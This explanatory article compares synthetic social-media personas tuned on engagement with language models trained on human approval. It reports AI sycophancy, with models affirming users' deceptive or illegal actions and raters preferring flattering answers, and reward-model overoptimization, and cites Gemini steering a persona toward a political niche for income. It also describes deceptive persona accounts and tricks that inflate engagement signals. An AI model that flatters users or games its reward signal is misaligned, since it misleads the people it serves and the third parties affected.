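# Synthetic personas tuned on audience reactions, and what they show about training AI on human approval

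## What it means to tune a persona on audience reactions

A synthetic persona is an invented character with a name, a look or a voice that someone presents to an audience. Some are virtual influencers, which post on social media, usually to earn money. Others are automated accounts that join arguments in online forums, or companion chatbots, which play a friend or a partner in private conversation. The operator is the person, studio or company that runs the persona and gains from its success. Operators can change almost anything about a persona, from hair color to political opinions, and can use the audience's reactions to decide which changes to keep. Developers of AI language models use human reactions in a similar way when they train a chatbot to give answers that people approve of. Personas therefore show, often in public, what optimizing for approval can do.

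To tune a persona on audience reactions, an operator produces a batch of posts, shows them to people, measures the reactions, and makes the next batch more like the posts that did well. After enough rounds, the persona can become something the operator never planned, because the operator needs only a number for comparing posts, not an explanation of why one succeeded. That number usually comes from engagement, meaning what audiences measurably do with content: view, replay, like, share, comment, reply, return or pay. An approval signal is any recorded human reaction that someone uses to choose or train a system's next output. It is also a proxy, something people optimize in place of what they want because they can measure it.

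### Four places where selection happens

In the simplest case, the operator looks at engagement figures and decides what to post. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement. An operator using this tactic only needs to know what an audience reacted to before.

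A reward model can take over the judging. It is trained on past human judgments to predict how well people will receive an output, and it gives the output a score. In best-of-n selection, the operator has a generator produce n candidates, scores them all with the reward model and shows only the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a language model experiment with n as high as 60,000, far more candidates than a person could read for each post. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the generator, so without the reward model it would go back to its ordinary output.

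Selection can also change the language model itself. A model's weights are the numbers that determine what text it produces, and fine-tuning changes them through further training on chosen examples. A developer can keep the outputs that a reward model scores highest and fine-tune the language model on them, a technique that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls rejection sampling. Whatever the audience rewarded then persists in new conversations, including those where nobody is measuring reactions.

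The operator doesn't control how the platform ranks posts. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by the reactions they predict each post will get, which is called engagement-based ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the core of the formula is typically a weighted sum of these predictions, alongside hundreds of other terms. The trade site PPC Land reports that the code X published in January 2026 predicts 15 reactions to every post, including likes, replies, time spent looking, blocks and reports. Because this ranking happens before the operator sees any figures, a post with few likes may have bored its audience or may never have reached it. An operator who copies the most successful posts is also partly copying the platform's choice of weights.

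### What each signal can miss

A view is weak evidence of interest. Since August 24, 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video plays only because the cursor is resting on it (YouTube, 2026). Creators' earnings depend on a stricter count of "engaged views", which require a click or a few seconds of watching. Longer attention is better evidence, but people also look at things they would rather not have seen. In an analysis of Twitter's ranking formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that rewarding posts that people pause on would amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking".

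Likes are more deliberate than clicks, and Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat them as stronger evidence that someone values an item. But a like doesn't show why. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a person who likes a celebrity's picture from the Grammys may care about the event, the artist or the dress. An operator who misreads the reason will make more of the wrong thing. Likes are also visible to others, so some may be gestures toward friends.

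Replies can reverse the meaning of the signal. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared their answers with their feeds. The algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. In an article republished by the technology site Stuff, the researchers attribute this to replies: people mostly like posts they agree with, but often reply to posts they object to, and the ranking gave replies much more weight. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The study was observational, so it cannot by itself establish the cause. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that angry replies had brought people more of the same content, and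 said that giving extra weight to predicted replies on friends' posts had since reduced this effect by an order of magnitude.

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a continued conversation. People may keep typing because they enjoy the exchange, because their question is still unanswered, or because they find it hard to stop, and we can't tell which from the length of the chat alone.

Ratings at least record people's judgment, but they do so at the moment of reading, before the advice has had any consequences. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots, some of which simply took the user's side. Participants rated the answers that took their side as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Ratings also depend on how the question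 is worded. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that people often answer quite differently when a survey asks whether a post angers them than when it asks whether the post would anger others.

Followers give up money when they pay and are unlikely to do so by accident, but their decision depends on what they believe. A follower who subscribes believing the persona is a real woman has paid for something that does not exist, and the operator counts the money like any other revenue.

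All these signals come disproportionately from the people who react most. A small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, and in a 2022 analysis at Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. People who dislike a persona mostly scroll past without reacting, and that rarely shows up in the data.

### The same loop in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this loop to a language model's weights. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two steps. First, people choose between pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely and answers with low ones less likely. The reward model takes the place of the audience in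 this second step, so training can run for far more rounds than people could judge. The raters are often paid workers rather than fans, but ordinary users can also provide feedback. In 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as another source of reward.

People most often associate RLHF with the failure called sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Because users are often right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that calls for correction. In the later, enlarged version of their study, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. If raters prefer answers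 that take their side, training on their choices will produce more such answers, just as an influencer persona tuned on the reactions of followers who enjoy flattery will become more flattering.

It is less certain how much of the sycophancy in actual models arises this way. In three datasets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found that much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only to predict text already defer to a wrong claim in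 the question, but that giving up a correct answer when the user objects mostly appears only after later training. Human approval is therefore one of several sources of sycophancy, and a model's sycophancy doesn't by itself prove that training on approval caused it.

### Drift, and whose interests count

Drift is a change in output that the approval signal rewards but that third parties, or the audience on reflection, would not endorse. The definition leaves out the operator because the operator may be satisfied with the change. For example, a persona that earns well by deceiving its followers about being human may meet all of its operator's targets, even though the followers would not endorse the deception.

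The phrase "on reflection" is there because people's clicks differ from their considered opinions. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the posts that tend to draw engagement from those that an ideal feed should put first. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more, on average, with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. The natural check on drift is to ask people what they want, but these stated preferences are expensive to collect and sensitive to the wording of the question. Platforms try to fill the gaps by predicting survey answers. At one platform in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, the predictions typically correlated with people's actual answers at only about 0.2.

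Third parties contribute no ratings to the tuning, even when a conversation affects them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single interaction with a sycophantic model left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The user may have been content with the conversation, but it also harmed the friend or partner on the other side of the quarrel.

Operators can lose too, if they measure over too short a time. For a random group of users, Facebook included fewer quality terms in the feed's ranking formula, which mainly added clickbait and pages built to carry ads. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years.

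### A worked example

Selecting posts by audience reactions can leave the audience worse off even when reactions partly reflect real value. Suppose every post has a value to the audience, V, and a separate attention-catching quality, A. The two are independent and normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for V and 2 for A, so posts differ more in how they catch attention than in what they are worth. Reactions measure V + A, but the audience's benefit is V − 0.5A, because catching attention does some harm. A post picked at random has an average benefit of 0.

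The operator publishes 100 posts and keeps the one with the strongest reactions.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so reactions have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.
2. Among 100 draws from a bell curve, the highest and the lowest lie on average 5.015 standard deviations apart, as Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, calculates. By symmetry the highest is half of that above the mean, about 2.51. The winning post therefore has a reaction score of about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6.
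3. On average, that score divides between V and A in proportion to their variances, a result that Gao and colleagues prove for this kind of case. One fifth of 5.6 is V, about 1.1, and four fifths is A, about 4.5.
4. The benefit is 1.1 − 0.5 × 4.5, or about −1.1.

The winning post is well above average in value, so an operator who inspects it will find something good in it. But it is also far above average in the harmful quality, and the harm outweighs the good. Selecting from more posts makes the result worse. The winner among 10 posts has a benefit of about −0.7, and the winner among 100 has a benefit of about −1.1.

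If A is harmless, the benefit is V, so the winner's 1.1 is a real gain, though less than half of the 2.5 the operator would get by selecting on V directly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this milder loss with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. If A is harmful but varies little, say with a standard deviation of 0.5, most of the difference in reactions comes from V, and selection works well.

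| Case | V of the winner | A of the winner | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful, standard deviation 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | −1.1 |
| A harmless, standard deviation 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| A harmful, standard deviation 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Selection on V itself | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

With the harm fixed at 0.5A, choosing by reactions helps the audience when the standard deviation of A is below about 1.4 and harms it above that. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a more general guarantee that, for normally distributed quantities, optimizing the proxy also serves the goal whenever the goal varies more than the discrepancy between the two. Here the discrepancy is 1.5A, so the guarantee holds for standard deviations of A up to about 0.7.

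In this model, the benefit either rises with selection from the start or falls from the start. Gao and colleagues observed a different pattern when they used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell. An operator who checked early would have seen real improvement and had no warning of the fall.

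## Virtual influencers run by studios

Studios that run virtual influencers tune them mostly by hand. A team writes a character, makes the pictures, sees how people respond and decides what to post next. The makers of Lil Miquela and Aitana López have talked freely about the writing and pictures but much less about the reactions they measure, so it is often unclear whether audience reactions shaped a particular trait.

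### Lil Miquela

The Los Angeles company Brud launched Lil Miquela on Instagram in 2016 as a 19-year-old Brazilian-American model and singer. *New Economies, New Stories*, Keeley's profile of Brud co-founder Trevor McFedries, appeared on the website of his investor Sequoia. It describes offices full of photographers, writers and computer-generated imagery (CGI) artists. The early posts were selfies with ice cream and confessional videos about falling in love. Keeley calls this a "proven influencer formula", which meant Brud could copy what had worked for human influencers before it had any results of its own.

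McFedries designed the character before she had an audience, so he guessed at what would appeal to the people he hoped to reach. He has said he gave her bangs of an awkward length to make her seem authentic, and an ethnically ambiguous face because he thought a diverse generation would like it. According to WBUR's *RIP Lil Miquela* (2024), he also wanted her stories to be as engaging as a Kardashian's and to make people more tolerant.

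In 2021 Brud let followers choose which of Lil Miquela's "memories" she should post next, from options the studio had written. They chose her first job, and the studio posted a picture of her at a hot dog stand, as the trade site VirtualHumans.org reported in *Brud, Creators of Virtual Human Lil Miquela, Announce a New Direction*.

The studio's worst-received story may also have grown out of audience reactions. In a 2019 video, Miquela described a ride-share passenger who asked whether she was real and then groped her. She said commenters asked her the same question every day. Viewers objected that Brud was appropriating the experiences of real victims, and the video is no longer online. The question had helped the account. The writer Mercedes Gonzales-Bazan told WBUR that people visited the page to work out what Miquela was. For years, Brud would say only that she was "as real as Rihanna".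 By 2024, Gonzales-Bazan thought the novelty had worn off and Miquela was becoming less prominent.

### Aitana López

The Barcelona agency The Clueless created Aitana, a pink-haired fitness enthusiast, after problems with human models and influencers stalled several of its projects. "We created her based on what society likes most," its founder Rubén Cruz told Llach (2024), in *Meet the Spanish AI model earning up to €10,000 a month*. The team studied which tastes and hobbies were trending, and chose her hair and an interest in gaming based on those trends. It meets every week to decide what Aitana will do, where she will go and which photos to post. Designers then make the pictures with AI and Photoshop.

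The clearest change the studio attributes to its audience came early, when the team gave Aitana a story. "In the first month, we realised that people follow lives, not images," one of the designers told Llach. Aitana now has a family, a cat, a zodiac sign and a celebrity crush, according to *She has 400,000 Instagram followers and major brand deals. She’s also AI*, a Fast Company article reposted by Blizine. Co-founder Diana Núñez told Fortune (2023) that many followers still professed their love after the press revealed that Aitana was artificial, and credited Aitana's relatable personality. In these interviews, the makers never say what they based their conclusions on, which could have been follower counts, comments or private messages.

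Núñez also said that the team can produce a month of content in one morning. At that speed, the team could easily try many variants and keep the best, but she described it as a way to produce more content and did not mention testing. The team also chats with fans who pay through the subscription platform Fanvue. It answers requests for photos but ignores men who flirt, so it turns down some engagement.

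Brands are a second audience, and they pay $6,000 to $8,000 for a typical sponsored post. When critics complained that the agency's models looked sexualized, the agency replied that brands would lose interest if it dropped that look. This is its most explicit statement about adjusting to demand, and it concerns advertisers rather than followers.

### Claims of data-driven design

The company Factory New described a far more mechanical process for its virtual rapper, FN Meka. Music Business Worldwide's 2021 interview *This robot rapper has 9m followers on TikTok* introduced Anthony Martini as a co-founder of the company. He said the company had created the character from thousands of data points from video games and social media. He also said that it could now "custom-create artists using elements proven to work", and that its own AI analyzed popular songs to recommend lyrics, chords and melodies.

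Capitol Records signed the virtual rapper FN Meka in August 2022 and dropped the project the same month, after the activist group Industry Blackout called it "an amalgamation of gross stereotypes". Fortune (2022) reported that Capitol apologized for not "asking enough questions about equity and the creative process". Anthony Martini, the project's spokesperson, then quit and took back much of what he had said about AI. According to Complete Music Update's *FN Meka spokesperson Anthony Martini quits project* (2022), he said that he had wanted to create intrigue, and that Black human performers had always written and performed the vocals. In *What I learned creating the first virtual rap star*, Martini later credited a team of singers, writers, producers and designers.

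He did not specifically withdraw the claim about data points, but neither account suggests that such data shaped the character. People wrote FN Meka's material, so their own taste and ordinary imitation explain the stereotypes just as well as drift does. If software had assembled the stereotypes from whatever was popular, the character would be a striking example of drift. Cruz's stated aim of building creative systems that can evolve and adapt, reported in Elisava's *Ruben Cruz, The Clueless*, calls for similar caution because he gives no measurement to which they would adapt.

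### What the engagement figures show

Outsiders can count some reactions themselves. In *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement*, Lebrecht, Tam and colleagues (2026) examined 157 human-like female Instagram profiles, each with more than 100,000 followers. They left out male profiles because they found only five. Their first measure, the like rate, divides a post's likes by the account's followers. For videos, they also recorded impressions, a measure of reach that they did not adjust for account size.

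Different profiles did best on each of these measures. Twelve videos passed 20 million impressions, and seven of them came from visibly computer-made characters, which made up only 9% of the sample. But many of the most viral videos came from the accounts with the most followers, and Instagram was promoting short videos at the time, so the artificial look may not be why they spread.

Nine of the eleven videos with a like rate above 1 came from photorealistic characters. That share, 82%, is slightly lower than the 91% of profiles in the sample that were photorealistic, although Lebrecht and colleagues see a shift toward realism in the result.

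The researchers judged that 122 of the 157 profiles kept a stable look, behavior and story. This fits The Clueless's claim that followers want a life to follow, but the sample contains no small or failed accounts, which may have been just as consistent. The researchers also recorded whether each profile had an exaggerated body, defined as a markedly amplified contrast between the waist and the bust or hips. Such bodies recurred in the successful posts, but the article does not show that they were more common there than in the rest of the sample. Three obese characters were also among those with the highest like rates, perhaps partly because viewers were mocking them.

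The study is descriptive and covers only large, established accounts, so it can show what successful virtual women look like but not what made them successful. Instagram's recommendations may also have skewed the selection, because the researchers found the profiles through their own account.

Marketers often claim that virtual influencers get three times the engagement of human ones. The claim goes back at least to *The Top Instagram Virtual Influencers in 2019* (2019), published by HypeAuditor, a company that sells data on influencers. HypeAuditor listed 30 of the most popular virtual accounts and compared their median engagement rates with worldwide figures for accounts of similar size. This comparison favors virtual influencers because it sets their most popular accounts against a general benchmark. The largest size band contained only one virtual account, Lil Miquela, with an engagement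 rate of 1.97%. HypeAuditor attributed the popularity of these accounts to press attention and being first, and expected the hype to fade.

HypeAuditor's *The Top Instagram Virtual Influencers in 2020* (2020) repeated the claim a year later for 88 accounts, even though 48% of them were losing followers and 49% had not posted for a month. The founder of VirtualHumans.org, which also launches virtual influencers, supplied the list.

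A larger comparison found the opposite. Researchers collected 99,680 Instagram posts from 2020 to 2022 by 424 beauty, fashion and lifestyle influencers, 77 of them virtual and 347 human, with comparable follower counts. Engagement, measured as likes plus comments divided by followers, averaged 5.48 for human influencers and 3.90 for virtual ones, a difference of about 40%. The difference was statistically significant, but whether an influencer was human accounted for only about 2% of the variation in engagement. The researchers had also removed 31 accounts with exceptionally high engagement, which would affect the comparison if many of them were virtual. Still, these figures don't support a threefold advantage for virtual influencers. The company Twicsy has published almost the reverse, reporting that sponsored posts by humans drew 2.7 times the engagement of those by AI influencers.

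Research on individual posts may be more useful to an operator. Jonah Berger, a marketing professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that virtual influencers' posts draw more engagement when the character appears with someone else, especially someone who looks human. He and his co-authors found that a companion makes the character seem more human, which leads people to trust it more. Berger said trust is otherwise low because everyone knows a virtual influencer cannot have tried the product. An operator who acted on this result would show the persona with companions, which would make it more persuasive without making its recommendations better informed.

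### Where the drifts come from

The sexualized look is well documented, and The Clueless blames brands for it. But Aitana's lingerie photos also earn money from individual subscribers on Fanvue. In a16z's *Your Favorite Creator Isn’t Real*, an investor who made her own AI personas recalls that earlier models could generate only conventionally very attractive people, so some of the uniformity could come from the software, before any audience reacts. Separating these causes would require tracking a character's look over time alongside its engagement and contracts, which neither the studio's interviews nor the Instagram study does.

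Audience feedback better explains invented experiences, since The Clueless says it added a life story because followers responded to one. In April 2026 Aitana appeared in front of the Ferris wheel at Coachella, holding a branded cupholder from a lip balm and tequila promotion. Gulf Today's *Meet the AI influencers taking over Coachella festival* (2026) pointed out that she had little use for either product. Many followers may enjoy this as fiction, in which case it is hardly drift, but others don't know it is fiction. Cruz told Llach that a well-known Latin American actor had asked Aitana out without realizing she did not exist, though the anecdote is also good publicity for the agency.

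There is less evidence of unlabelled advertising by these two studios. Being vague about whether a character is real is not the same as hiding a payment, although WBUR credits Miquela's ambiguity with helping her win deals with BMW and Calvin Klein. Some virtual influencers are also open about being artificial. Calling oneself a "virtual human" or mentioning CGI was a common theme in a sample of 5,000 posts by virtual influencers from the 2020–2022 data.

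The Clueless told Fast Company that it prefers to be transparent, and that an AI label should not matter "as long as that tag doesn't affect the algorithm". Only one of these cases tested whether a label has an effect, and the test was tiny. The a16z investor left 20 TikTok videos of an AI persona unlabelled, in breach of the platform's terms. TikTok labelled eight of them itself, and she saw no effect on their performance or the comments.

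### Disclosure rules

The Clueless also told Fast Company that the law did not require sponsored posts to disclose AI unless they depicted real people or were presented as news. Several rules in effect by late 2026 go further. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's 2024 text applies this rule from August 2, 2026. Its definition of a deep fake covers realistic images of existing people, places and events, so a convincing picture of an invented woman at a real festival would seem to qualify. Evidently creative or fictional works need only a less obtrusive notice.

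A New York law passed in December 2025, and effective from June 2026, requires anyone who produces an advertisement to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know it contains. A synthetic performer is a generated figure that passes for a human but is not a recognizable real person.

The US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies the ban on deceptive advertising, call for disclosure of payments that the audience would not expect. Since 2023, they have covered endorsers who only appear to be individuals. Under the guides, an advertisement may present an endorser as a user of the product only if the endorser really uses it, which no virtual influencer can do.

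## Emily Hart and Doublespeed: accounts built to gain engagement

The studios behind Lil Miquela and Aitana seldom say which reactions made them change a character. A 22-year-old medical student in northern India, who uses the pseudonym Sam, has said much more about Emily Hart, the AI-generated American nurse he ran on Instagram in early 2026. Ej Dickson told his story in Wired in April 2026, and Sam described his methods at length in the KQED podcast episode *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. Wired saw a transcript of his exchanges with a chatbot, but almost all the claims about the account's growth and earnings come from Sam alone.

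### How Emily Hart became political

Sam was looking for a side income when he found an AI-generated blonde soldier on Instagram who posed with Donald Trump and had a very large audience. He tried to make an Indian version and gave up. Google's Gemini, which he used for the pictures, could not produce a convincing Indian woman, and he found that Indian men did not spend money the way Americans did. He gives no engagement figures for this attempt, so we can't tell how much the audience's reactions influenced his decision to quit.

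For the American version, Sam asked Gemini what kind of woman to create. Gemini's response was that a pretty face was not enough and that followers needed a personality to connect with. The Clueless says it learned much the same lesson from Aitana's first month. Sam also got the name from Gemini. The first Emily was a fairly generic nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City. Sam began posting in January 2026 and says the first four or five private messages all came from Trump supporters who seemed to be in their 60s or 70s.

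Gemini's part in the next step is in dispute. According to The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer says ‘super dumb’* (2026), the transcript shows that Gemini warned Sam that a generic attractive woman would compete with "a million other models". Sam then listed some ways to make her more appealing, and Gemini recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche", named for Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", because older conservative men in the US often had more disposable income and were more loyal. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) adds that Gemini called the niche a "cheat code". A Google spokesperson replied that the examples from Wired showed Gemini answering a question about how to reach people with specific political beliefs. Since Sam supplied the options, the transcript does not show that Gemini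 would have suggested a political persona unprompted.

The sources also disagree about the order of events. KQED places the messages from Trump supporters before Gemini's advice, which would mean the audience's reactions prompted the turn to politics. ThePrint, summarizing Wired, places the advice before the account existed, in which case a chatbot's forecast prompted the turn and the messages only confirmed it. Either way, Sam already knew that an AI-generated Trump supporter could succeed, because he had started out by copying one.

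After the turn to politics, the feedback is easier to follow. Sam studied how Trump supporters talk online and spent up to an hour a day making posts in favor of gun rights and against immigration and abortion. He believed none of it. KQED reports that the more divisive a caption was, the more engagement it drew, and he wrote captions to suit. One declared that abortion was murder and that all illegal immigrants must be deported. Sam called the approach "rage bait" and said that criticism from liberals made the posts more visible too. (The next section covers experiments on why divisive posts do well.)

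Sam says the account took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers and one more week to reach 14,000 or 15,000. He earned a few thousand dollars a month from T-shirts and from subscriptions on Fanvue, where Aitana's fans also pay.

Sam chose some details of Emily's appearance to hide the image generator's mistakes, not just to appeal to her audience. He agrees that her red MAGA cap helped with the audience, but he also used it because the generator made mistakes with hair. She wore sunglasses, even indoors and at night, because it got the eyes wrong. An outsider comparing successful accounts could not have known these technical reasons.

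### Clips made to be replayed

To get viewers to replay his posts, Sam made clips of four to six seconds that showed an ordinary picture of Emily and then, for a split second, a different one. Viewers who wanted to see the second picture tried to pause on it, and when they missed it they replayed the clip, often four to six times. Sam thought Instagram would treat the replays as a sign that the clip was very good and recommend it to more people. He says his posts normally got 200 or 300 views and these clips got between 10,000 and 50,000.

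A replay is usually reasonable evidence that someone enjoyed a video, but people replayed this one only because it was too fast to see. Sam had found a way to raise the proxy without making anything people valued more, and he could repeat it with any picture and any song. Trump supporters who liked one of the captions at least agreed with it, whereas viewers can't have preferred a picture they kept missing to one they could look at.

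Sam doesn't know how Instagram's ranking treated the replays, but his figures suggest that replays alone don't account for the increase in views. If Instagram counted every replay as a view and each person watched six times, the 10,000 views came from about 1,700 people, more than five times the 300 who could at most have seen an ordinary post. The ranking may have shown the clips to more people because of the replays, as Sam believes, or because of something else in the clips. The account may also have been growing at the time. Sam doesn't mention posting a comparable clip without the hidden picture.

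His other figures are much larger. He told KQED that the account had 20 million views in its fastest-growing week. Daily Dot's *The now-banned viral MAGA influencer is, well, AI* quotes a remark of his, posted by Dickson, that every clip was getting 3 million or 5 million views. These numbers could describe a later, more successful period, but they don't fit easily with a trick that raised views to 50,000 at best. One X user quoted by ThePrint doubted the whole story, saying that the account had 3,800 followers and few likes. Instagram had removed the original account by then, so the user may have been looking at a different one.

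### The liberal version, and subscribers who knew

Sam also tried a persona for liberals, a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posted selfies with coffee in Brooklyn. It failed, and people mostly ignored it or called it AI slop. Sam concluded that liberals were smart and that Trump supporters were "super dumb".

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Dickson thought the liberal persona was generic and less fully developed than Emily, who had by then been through weeks of adjustment. Sam tried only one account for each side, and an account can fail for reasons unrelated to its audience's intelligence. His explanation also fits poorly with his claim that he told Fanvue subscribers Emily was artificially generated and they didn't mind. Two or three wrote that they had suspected it but would support her because she supported Trump and the Republicans. If they knew and stayed,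 her success with them didn't depend on convincing them she was human.

Even so, these subscribers were backing the account for its politics without knowing that its operator thought their politics ridiculous. Others asked whether Emily was real and then talked about their failing marriages or the death of a parent. Dickson believes they were paying to feel a human connection and were willing to suspend disbelief to get it. Fanvue's tool for writing replies based on earlier messages let Sam automate his side of the conversation. A subscriber who accepted that the pictures were generated could still have thought a person was writing to him.

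We also hear only about the subscribers who wrote back. Those who felt cheated could have cancelled without saying why. Sam's disclosures went to people on Fanvue, while the much larger Instagram audience saw the captions on an account with no AI label.

Instagram removed the account in February 2026, citing "fraudulent" activity. A Facebook page for Emily was still up when Wired published its story on April 21 but seemed to be gone two days later. Sam told Wired he had no regrets and did not feel he had been scamming people, although Dickson had the impression that he felt guilty about the deception.

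### Doublespeed

Sam ran one successful account by himself. Doublespeed, a San Francisco company founded in 2025 with $1 million from the venture capital firm a16z, sells the use of AI-generated accounts in bulk. Advertisers pay $1,500 to $7,500 a month, according to *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (Maiberg, 2025). The most expensive plan allows 3,000 posts a month, or $2.50 a post. AI generates most of the content and a person touches it up. The company tries to make its accounts pass for ordinary users so that platforms won't remove them.

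Doublespeed is unusually open about tuning on audience reactions. "The best performing content becomes the training data for what comes next," the company says on its website, and "Winners get cloned, not repeated." It offers to turn one video into 100 variations with different openings, formats and lengths. This resembles best-of-n selection, except that the audience does the judging, so the company has to show even the weak versions to real people to learn which ones perform best.

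The available descriptions don't establish that Doublespeed fine-tunes a model on its successful posts, though the phrase "training data" suggests it. In *How to Make Viral Content 100% Using AI in 2025*, a software company's recap of an interview with co-founder Zuhair Lakhani, Morgan writes that the system records each post's views, likes, comments and shares and learns which formats, opening lines and images do best. Clients start from templates, some of which the platform extracts from recent viral videos. A program that tallied results and picked the best templates, without changing any model's weights, would fit this account equally well. The company's listing on its investor's site, a16z's *Doublespeed*, says that its "autonomous creators learn from every interaction", which is no more specific.

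Lakhani has said, as proof that the system works, that one client got 4.7 million views in under four weeks from 15 accounts. That is an average of about 313,000 views per account, but one account could have drawn nearly all of them. He also chose which client to talk about. To show that the accounts had learned anything, he would need to compare them with accounts that posted similar material without using the feedback.

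A hacker provided the first outside look at the business. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reported that he could control more than 1,000 of the company's smartphones, and still had access weeks after telling Doublespeed about the flaw. He also supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. 404 Media found that about 200 of them were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads. The other 200 may not have started advertising yet. The company's own pitch claims many more accounts than the hacker listed, "thousands of social accounts", and Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale* puts the number in the tens of thousands.

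One account's persona was "Chloe Davis", a middle-aged woman who appeared in almost 200 slideshows. She usually talked about her aches and ailments, and the last picture always showed someone using a particular brand of massage roller. Another persona, supposedly a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that the supplements industry was a scam while promoting a moringa supplement. In some pictures she held up the bottle, whose label was gibberish. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated people, and it added labels to the accounts that 404 Media pointed out to it.

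The missing disclosures look like part of the method. Morgan reports that Lakhani advises opening with a problem, showing a few solutions that take too much effort, and then presenting the client's product as the easy one. A post that offers only the product feels like an advertisement and sells less. If that is right, a system that rewards views and sales will favor posts whose commercial purpose is hard to see. That would be drift in the strict sense, since viewers would be unlikely to approve of it if asked. But Lakhani gives this as his own advice, so we can't conclude that the feedback loop produced the tactic. The hacker's material, as 404 Media describes it, shows what the accounts were selling but not how their posts changed in response to engagement.

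A hacker has since broken in again and tried to make the accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*. Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism* (2026), which draws on a profile in New York Magazine, reports that the company claims a waiting list of about 6,000 businesses but that its profiles still need human input, so they are not yet autonomous creators. There is also reason to doubt the waiting list figure. Lakhani told his interviewer that he had once started a waiting list for his father's restaurant to make places seem scarce, and had declared the first evening full when 20 people had signed up for 100 places.

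### AI pictures on Facebook, and what came after

This kind of account existed before Sam and Doublespeed used it. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some pages used the images to send people to websites full of advertising, and some tried to sell products that did not exist or to collect personal details. Others had no obvious purpose beyond growing their audience. One post with an AI-generated image had 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

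Many people who saw these pictures did not follow the pages that posted them. Facebook was filling more of its feed with posts from accounts that users did not follow, and DiResta and Goldstein suspected that the ranking favored the images because they were likely to draw engagement, though they could not observe it directly. When a page gets most of its audience from recommendations, its operator has a strong incentive to make what the platform recommends, more than what existing followers want.

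By 2026 the pictures came with names and life stories. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026) describes Jessica Foster, an AI-generated American soldier who gained more than a million Instagram followers in about four months. Her first post asked straight men who liked an "American army girl" to comment. Later pictures showed her with Trump, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi, and her 50 or so posts drew more than 100,000 comments. Some commenters pointed out that she was artificial, but many just admired her. Her unknown operator responds quickly to the news. After the Washington Post asked for comment, the account posted a picture of her on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz.

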